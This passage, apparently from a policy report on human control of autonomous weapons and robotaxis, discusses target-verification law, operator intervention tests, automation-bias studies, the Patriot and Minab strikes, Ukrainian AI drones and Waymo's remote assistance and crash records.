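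The treaty's wording supports Sari, since it refers to "the objectives to be attacked" rather than to types of objective. Court rulings also support Sari. In the Pavle Strugar case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the Dragomir Milošević case, appeal judges rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. An army that declares a whole valley "military" and sends in autonomous weapons would have the same difficulty justifying its attacks.

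Military manuals also treat verification as an ongoing duty. The British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once its unit moves. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of that person before a planned attack.

Sari's interpretation seems the better reading of the law, though it is not stricter in every respect. Under the ICRC's view, a long or wide mission is lawful only if people can assess every possible strike in advance. That may be possible for radars in an empty desert, but for vehicles in a town this requirement would rule out almost any mission that lasts longer than the reconnaissance stays accurate. Under Sari's view, verification can continue after launch, because the machine may supply some of the missing information or an operator may receive it over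 a link. An army could abuse this by treating every match the machine reports as a completed verification, even when a third of the matches are wrong.

Leaving verification open also complicates the proportionality assessment. Sari points out that an attacker can make this assessment only after establishing that the target is a military objective. If the target is still unknown at launch, nobody can yet weigh its value against the harm to nearby civilians. Somebody must then do so during the flight, or the attacker must have chosen an area where almost no civilians could be near any target.

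The word "feasible" limits the attacker's duty to check the target. The drafters of the protocol rejected an absolute duty to get the target right, so an honest mistake after proper checks isn't necessarily a violation. But an army that buys a weapon without a communications link and sends it out for six hours shouldn't be able to argue that further checks weren't feasible, because its own choice of weapon made them infeasible.

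States also disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, whereas France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the original example, 64% of matches are right, which would meet the Norwegian test if the match were the only evidence, but probably not the French and Spanish one. After 600 civilian vehicles have passed through, fewer than 40% are right, and the weapon fails both tests. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a wrong identification would cause. Even so, the example shows that a flight can become unlawful simply by lasting too long.

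In practice, people should apply both views. They should complete as much of the assessment as possible before launch, as the ICRC wants, and limit the mission to the time their information will stay accurate. If the mission has to last longer, they need a way to update the assessment before each strike.

### The bans that the ICRC wants

Setting sound operating limits requires somebody to predict roughly what the weapon will do inside them. If nobody knows the false-match rate, or if the weapon's behaviour changes as it learns, planners can't do the calculation above and have no sound basis for choosing an area or a duration. This is the main reason the ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. In August it urged states to keep the draft's ban on using a system whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit. It described this ban, together with the predictability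 and reliability requirements that states later removed, as a way to implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

The second ban proposed by the ICRC would cover weapons that target people. It would outlaw any system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. Harpy would remain legal because its profile describes a radio signal, even though its strikes may kill a radar's crew. A gun that searched for human shapes and fired by itself would be illegal even in an area without civilians.

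The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, because soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets but may look much like those still fighting. A smaller search area would put fewer civilians at risk, but it wouldn't help the software recognise a surrender.

The ICRC also fears that governments would use these weapons outside war. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when it finds a person is unlikely to meet that standard. Finally, armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify the weapons. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

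### The reply from states that oppose new prohibitions

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States argue existing law is enough. The rules of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and attacks on people who are surrendering, whatever weapon the attacker uses. In September, Russia's delegate said there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Türkiye didn't want the Group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty. India, which is more open to a future framework, warned against stigmatising new technologies and obstructing legitimate research.

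According to Just Security, some military powers also hesitate to restrict technologies that could reduce civilian harm by making the use of force more discriminate. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply even to one that had proved better than soldiers at recognising a surrender.

The argument that existing law is enough is fairly strong against a ban on unpredictable weapons. The December draft prohibited their use only where the rules of war already required predictable and limited effects, so it added little beyond clarity. The argument is weaker against a ban on targeting people. Under a general rule, each army decides whether its own weapon can recognise a wounded soldier, whereas a specific ban would settle the matter before anyone built the weapon. States have agreed to specific bans before, for example when they banned blinding lasers instead of relying only on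 the general rule against unnecessary suffering.

Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians depends on their error rates in realistic conditions, so it is unfortunate that, according to IANS, the American and Russian delegations had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the report. The chair acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard such words as agreed legal terms, which may be a fair objection to the drafting. But a government that defends these weapons as more accurate than soldiers needs to measure how reliably they identify their targets and let others check the results.

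## Testing whether the operator can intervene in time

Harpy's crew can control the weapon only through the limits it sets before launch. Many other weapons have an operator who watches a screen and is supposed to be able to stop an attack that is going wrong. To find out whether the operator really can, a reviewer has to check that they have the information, time, understanding and authority to intervene, and a working link to the weapon. If any one of these is missing, the operator can't stop the attack. For example, an operator who sees a school bus pull up beside the target can't call off the attack if the enemy is jamming the radio.

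### What to check, and how

The operator needs information that would distinguish a wrong target from a right one. A display that reads "radar, 94% match" only shows the machine's conclusion. A reviewer can test the display by including wrong targets in simulated missions, such as a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, and counting how many the operators catch. The reviewer shouldn't tell the operators how many to expect. If operators approve wrong targets as often as right ones, the display isn't helping them tell the difference.

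The time test runs from when the display first shows that something is wrong to the last moment when the weapon can still break off its attack, which may be well before impact. If the average operator only just intervenes in time, roughly half will be too late, so the slowest responses matter more than the average. Reviewers should also vary how quickly the software gives its advice. They could borrow the design of *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), which uses a virtual-reality drone task to compare an AI that marks targets instantly and is right 78% of the time with one that takes about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and is right 90% of the time.

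For this purpose, operators understand a machine if they know how it goes wrong. Testers should check this by showing them a series of scenes, asking where the software is likely to make a mistake, and comparing their answers with its actual errors, because a quiz on the manual won't show what they know about its failures.

Authority means that operators may stop an attack without asking anyone, and that nobody will punish them if the stop proves unnecessary. Besides reading the written rules, a reviewer should check how often operators have overruled the machine and what happened to them afterwards. No overrides in a thousand recommendations could mean that the machine is excellent or that the operators are powerless, and the planted mistakes help to show which. The controls may also restrict operators. In the drone-oversight experiment *Don't blame me* (2026), participants had up to seven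 seconds to choose among six actions, some of which the software had greyed out, or to reject them all. A reviewer should check whether "stop" is similarly unavailable on a real console at any stage of an attack.

Finally, the order to stop has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to obey it. Engineers should test this at full range, under jamming and during the final dive, and record what the weapon does when the link drops.

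### Two sums

Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to notice that a target looks wrong, 10 to check it, 4 to decide and 1 to transmit the order to stop, for a total of 18 seconds. If the weapon strikes 12 seconds after selecting the target, the order arrives 6 seconds too late.

Noticing, deciding and transmitting take 8 seconds, which leaves the operator less than 4 seconds for a check that takes 10. Training might help a little, but the operator would probably skip the check and either let every attack go ahead or stop every one that looked slightly odd.

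The effect of a slow operator depends on what the weapon does without an order. A weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it may carry out a wrongful strike before the operator intervenes, while one that waits for approval may miss its target. Waiting for approval is safer for civilians, but a gun that shoots down incoming rockets can't wait 18 seconds, and a rocket it misses may kill the people the gun is protecting.

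The other calculation is the operator's workload. If one person watches 10 machines, each machine raises 6 alerts an hour, and each alert takes 60 seconds to handle, then the 60 alerts fill the entire hour. The operator has no time to rest, double-check anything, or notice a problem that no machine flagged.

The trouble starts well before the tenth machine, because alerts don't politely arrive one after another. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator can start on a new one:

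average wait = (b × 60 seconds) ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

where b is the share of the hour that the operator spends on alerts.

| Machines | Share of the hour spent on alerts | Average wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 7.5 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With five machines, the operator is free half the time, which a manager might see as spare capacity. But half of all new alerts come in while the operator is dealing with an earlier one, and those wait a minute on average. A 12-second attack is over long before that. (The same arithmetic applies to the remote staff who help robotaxis.)

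### Patriot crews had a minute

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is more than three times the 18 seconds in the first calculation, so a shortage of time doesn't fully explain the mistake.

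The Patriot crew lacked information. The system's software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile because the aircraft's descent fitted the stored criteria. Those criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery sent an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew therefore couldn't see who was flying where across the wider area.

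The crew also lacked understanding, because their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system rather than recognise false alarms. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had the authority to fire and followed the rules of engagement.

A second battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war. Nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, but enemy missiles were so rare that those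 two mistakes made up 18% of the engagements. The same effect made a third of the matches wrong in the earlier example with civilian vehicles.

Hawley traces the crews' trust in the machine to decisions others had made years before. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training, which was largely rote drills, didn't cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had taught them. He defines effective supervision as soldiers making the final decision to fire, and he doesn't count uncritical agreement with the machine as a decision.

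The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operation "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley reports that it also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on, which is close to the planted-mistake test above. However, the Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, and two incidents are too few to show how often a better-informed crew would have held its fire.

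### Experiments on trusting the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Researchers can measure this bias by giving many people the same bad advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest such experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the real rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly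 from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the adviser was an AI, the likelihood of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

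However, switching is a poor measure of automation bias because it counts people who corrected a mistake along with people who made one. The respondents also did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. We can learn from the experiment who relies on advice, but much less about whether they rely on it too much.

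Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to an answer in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

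Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. When Kahn and colleagues took only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the figures were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. A reviewer should use these figures. Even future officers with the evidence in front of them followed the AI's wrong advice about one time in twelve.

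The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to well-tested advisers, switching nearly twice as often with them (8.5%) as with advisers still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and presents this as a sign of distrust. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials behind it almost equals the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Distrust can still kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected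 that identification.

### What volunteers and simulations can't show

Studies that test ordinary volunteers may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks and earn more by working fast. These studies asked them to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks like those in their real work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

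Simulations may also understate automation bias. In both aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, so an attentive person would soon have become suspicious. A real system may be right for months before its first serious mistake. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

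The cadets did well, but they had volunteered for a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They weren't at the end of a night shift, and no commander was pressing them for targets. The survey also tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which may be the more dangerous error. A reviewer should treat these percentages as a reason to test the real crew on the real console, not as an estimate of how that crew will perform.

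### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

Russian jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot just before impact. One response is to build drones that can finish the attack without it. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack with Bumblebee, which completes a strike after a person has picked the target. A Russian drone team seemed to be using some abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, a border village. Two pilots had attacked with ordinary drones and lost them to jamming. A third pilot, known as Lipa, used a Bumblebee. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and Lipa locked on and switched the dive to software control. The drone lost contact with both men near the ground but still hit the wall.

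Such drones were common in 2026, but these reports don't give a percentage. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that "many" of the country's drones can hold a locked target after losing the signal, as the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg reported. Bumblebee alone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, according to its maker, and pilots said the total had since multiplied. But VTC News also reported that drones under full human control still caused most of the casualties. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, gave one reason in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), saying that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

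Lipa chose the building and when to attack it, but he couldn't change his mind after the link dropped. He was then much like a gunner who has fired a shell, and if the dive lasts only a few seconds, he could learn little in that time anyway. The useful test is to measure the longest gap between the lock and the impact, and ask what people or vehicles could enter the camera's view during it. Engineers could also make a drone break off its attack whenever it loses the signal, but the Russians could then defeat it with a jammer, so Ukraine is unlikely to want this.

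The pilot of another drone, the Hornet, may have less choice. Zhluktenko lists it among the drones that keep following a target after a person has locked on to it. But in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". The two accounts may describe different missions. The pilot picks a vehicle in Zhluktenko's account, but only a place and a kind of target in Brown's. Brown's version makes the Hornet closer to Harpy than to Bumblebee. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself might malfunction on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. If the drone has no link by then,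 only limits set beforehand can protect those people.

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia also uses AI drones and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### When a person only approves the list

Decision-support systems only propose targets, so they don't count as autonomous weapons. But two recent wars give reasons to doubt that a person who approves each target has more control than one who launches a weapon and waits.

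In Gaza, Israel used software called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to review each Lavender recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept in an identification.

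The dispute over the seconds matters less than it might seem. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was the commanders' choice of threshold, which covered everyone on the list. An operator with five minutes per name would have enough time, but could still do little for a man whose score was above the threshold without independent evidence about him and permission to act on it.

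The second case is the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

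Planners fed that listing into Maven, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told the newspaper that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected that. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure this kind of error, in which people do nothing because the machine raises no alarm.

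A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed humans rather than AI, because people had supplied the stale data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Public reporting does not establish that an AI decided to attack a school, as The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

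Even if all of that is true, control may still have been poor. The database would have been wrong without Maven, but when staff spent hours preparing a target list, they had more opportunity to check a recent photograph and see the football pitch. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, the AI model inside Maven, also drafted legal justifications for strikes. If a justification relies on the same outdated database entry as the target list, a legal review based on it can only repeat the mistake.

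The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a proper check for civilians took two hours per target, one person would have needed more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. It is uncertain whether such a check would have caught the mistake, but UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

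The officer approving that list can refuse any single target, but has many entries to review in little time and may not know that the entry for one site is a decade old. A crew that sends Harpy over an empty desert for one hour can't call off any strike, but it has recent reconnaissance showing that the only targets there are military radars. On this evidence, the crew has better control, even though its weapon is fully autonomous.

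The officer's power to refuse could still be more useful than the crew's precautions if the software helped people use it. It could show when a person last checked each site, and commanders could cap how many targets one officer approves in an hour. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some. This is an improvement, but it also gives staff more reason to assume that Maven will warn them, as they wrongly did in February. Someone should test whether they still catch errors themselves by planting a few out-of-date school records in the database and seeing who notices.

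## Applying the same tests to driverless vehicles

A Waymo taxi isn't a weapon, so the standards for weapons don't bind it. But it can kill somebody by mistake. Its passengers and everyone else on the road depend on limits people set beforehand and on staff who are supposed to help when it gets stuck. Unlike weapons, driverless cars also have a public record of how well these arrangements work.

### How a robotaxi handles a pedestrian

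In January 2026 a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the car was last in a queue of five at a junction, and she hurried across the road through the gap in front of it. A driverless Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

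In an encounter like this, a driverless car's software must complete five steps many times a second. A weapon that seeks out vehicles has to do something similar.

| Step | Robotaxi | Weapon that hunts vehicles | Critical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks out a moving object between stopped cars | Picks out an object on a road | Identifying |
| Classify | Labels it a pedestrian | Matches it to a target profile | Identifying |
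| Predict | Estimates where she will be in the next few seconds | Estimates where the vehicle will be | Supports engaging |
| Choose | Picks a path and speed that keep clear of her | Picks which matching object to attack | Selecting |
| Act | Brakes or steers | Strikes | Engaging |

The first three steps are so alike that engineers could use much of the same software for both machines. The fourth step differs because the car's software rejects any path that passes too close to something it has labelled a pedestrian, whereas a match gives the weapon's software a reason to attack.

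### How far the difference of purpose goes

Because the purposes differ, caution requires designers to make a car act on a doubtful match and a weapon disregard it. If the car's software puts the chance that a blurred shape is a person at 30%, the car should brake, because a needless stop usually does little harm and a missed pedestrian may die. If a weapon's software puts the chance that a shape is a tank at 30%, the weapon should hold fire. A car's classifier is deliberately set to flag possible people on weak evidence, so an army that used it to find people would get far too many matches.

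Purpose also explains why nobody has to approve each of the car's encounters. A Harpy that works perfectly still destroys something, so somebody has to judge whether the law allows that particular strike. That judgement isn't needed for a driverless taxi, which has no lawful targets and hits nobody when it works perfectly. Regulators can therefore assess the car largely by counting its crashes.

The good intentions behind a driverless car matter much less once something goes wrong. A pedestrian the software fails to detect is in as much danger as a civilian a weapon mistakes for a soldier, and a company can't excuse poor testing by saying it meant the car to avoid people.

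People also make choices that largely determine the outcome before the encounter starts. Suppose the software takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 17 mph the car needs about 6.4 metres to stop, and at 10 mph it needs less than 3. If a child steps out 4 metres ahead, even perfect perception won't prevent a collision at the higher speed. Whoever decides how fast the car may pass a queue outside a school has some real control over what happens to that child, much as Harpy's crew has control through the area it chooses. (The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after Waymo reported the crash.)

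### Limits on where the car may drive

A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. It is the civilian version of a weapon's operating limits. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving without needing a person to take over, but only inside their domain.

A domain is fairly easy to enforce when its boundary is a fixed line on a map, but much harder when a construction crew can start work in the afternoon on a road that was inside the domain that morning. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned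 driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides everywhere.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after similar incidents in the spring, and that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. A reviewer should therefore ask both what a car's domain is and how the car recognises that it has left it.

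### When the car can't continue

A car that can't continue has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually a controlled stop. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the driverless-car company Motional explained that if the connection fails while remote staff are helping, its car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops. Cars have an advantage here over loitering munitions, which have to keep flying, come down somewhere or destroy themselves.

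Stopping isn't always safe, though. Robotaxis that shut down during a San Francisco power cut disrupted traffic. In a worse case, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then mistook the impact for a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her. Moving out of traffic is normally sensible after a crash, but the car didn't detect that she was underneath it.

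### Help from a distance

*Remote assistance* means that a distant person gives a driverless car information or advice without driving it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents respond to requests from the cars but don't monitor them continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, though Waymo says they have done so only in training. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

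In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars for each agent. Not every car is on the road at once, and the agents' workload also depends on how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

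Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how often its cars can get remote help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of attention a week, during which the fleet drives about four million miles. If each request took a minute and the agents never had a break, they could handle one request for every 5.7 miles. The real rate must be lower, since agents need spare time to answer quickly, but it could be a tenth or a thousandth of that. Motional says that unusual static obstacles have fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that its cars have got better at driving around such obstacles, but not how many requests remain.

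Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. That delay would matter a good deal if the agents were steering, but it matters less when they give advice, because a car that has already stopped to send a question can usually wait.

An incident in Austin, Texas, in January shows how remote help can go wrong even when there is plenty of time. An empty Waymo had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arms out, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. The car sent a question to an agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. (Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.)

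The agent had time, a working link and the authority to keep the car where it was. Investigators haven't yet established why the agent gave the wrong answer. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject unsuitable suggestions, but in this case the car was doing the right thing until the agent intervened. Companies could measure how often agents make this kind of error by adding recorded scenes with known answers to their work, as in the planted-mistake test for weapons operators.

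Remote assistance has another weakness, which better agents wouldn't fix. An agent gets involved only if the software registers uncertainty. When the software makes a mistake without registering any, it doesn't send a question, and the people in Michigan have no reason to look. Staff who relied on Maven to flag old intelligence had much the same problem.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

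The most useful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. During the period it covers, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial collisions to the federal government, while human drivers left many real crashes unreported, so comparing raw counts would be biased against robotaxis. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

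That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which is larger and more recent. The company uses the same federal crash reports, adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and lets anyone download the data. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo staff, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

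| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes causing injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | Not compared | 95% fewer |
| Pedestrians | 1 crash, too few to judge | 93% fewer injury crashes |
| Cyclists | 3 crashes, too few to judge | 86% fewer injury crashes |

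Two groups with different interests and somewhat different methods got almost the same figure for injuries, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary city streets. The evidence on pedestrians comes mainly from Waymo. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

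Neither comparison shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths separately.

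Some of the advantage in injuries also comes from having fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. This doesn't affect the overall crash rate. It is partly a real benefit, since a person who isn't in the car can't be hurt in it, but it doesn't measure how well the car drives.

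A more awkward problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to extract facts from them and checked the results against the separate coded fields in the federal reports. The coded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's results matched in only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions to decide which crashes to count. Even so, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had missed more than two real crashes for every one they counted, which seems unlikely.

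The crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, so a regulator who looked only at crashes would have missed the incidents with the bus in Austin and the three cars in the construction zone. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school-bus violations under review came after Waymo said it had finished installing its software fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

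And all of this applies to Waymo. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody outside them can calculate their rates.

### Why there is no such record for weapons

Teoh and colleagues could make their comparison because the law requires companies to report crashes, Waymo publishes its mileage, and police forces keep records on human drivers. Armies don't publish equivalent data for autonomous weapons. It also isn't clear what unit would replace the mile. Errors could be counted per hour of searching, per object scanned or per strike, and each would give a different rate.

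Mistakes are also much harder to see with weapons than with cars. A car crash leaves a damaged car in the street, and usually video from several cameras. A munition destroys itself and much of the evidence, often in territory the attacker can't visit, and the surviving witnesses may be people the attacker doesn't believe. Journalists and UN investigators established a good deal about the Minab school strike, but the Pentagon still hadn't released its own findings by late November. Armies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knew exactly when a weapon fails could create those conditions, but it also makes a poor record easy to hide.

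Even a complete record for autonomous weapons would go out of date faster than Waymo's crash record, because soldiers put up decoys and change their camouflage, whereas pedestrians don't try to deceive a taxi. The 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 are about the closest thing the public has to a crash record for such weapons, and they covered a few weeks of one war.

An army could still record how long each weapon searched, what it matched, what it struck and what later inspection found, and let outsiders with security clearance examine the results. Until somebody does this, the robotaxis' record can't support a claim that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

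### The supervisor in the Uber crash

Several researchers have applied the tracking and tracing conditions to driving, asking whether a car responds to the relevant human reasons and whether someone who understands the car can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio studied cars that switch between a human driver and software.

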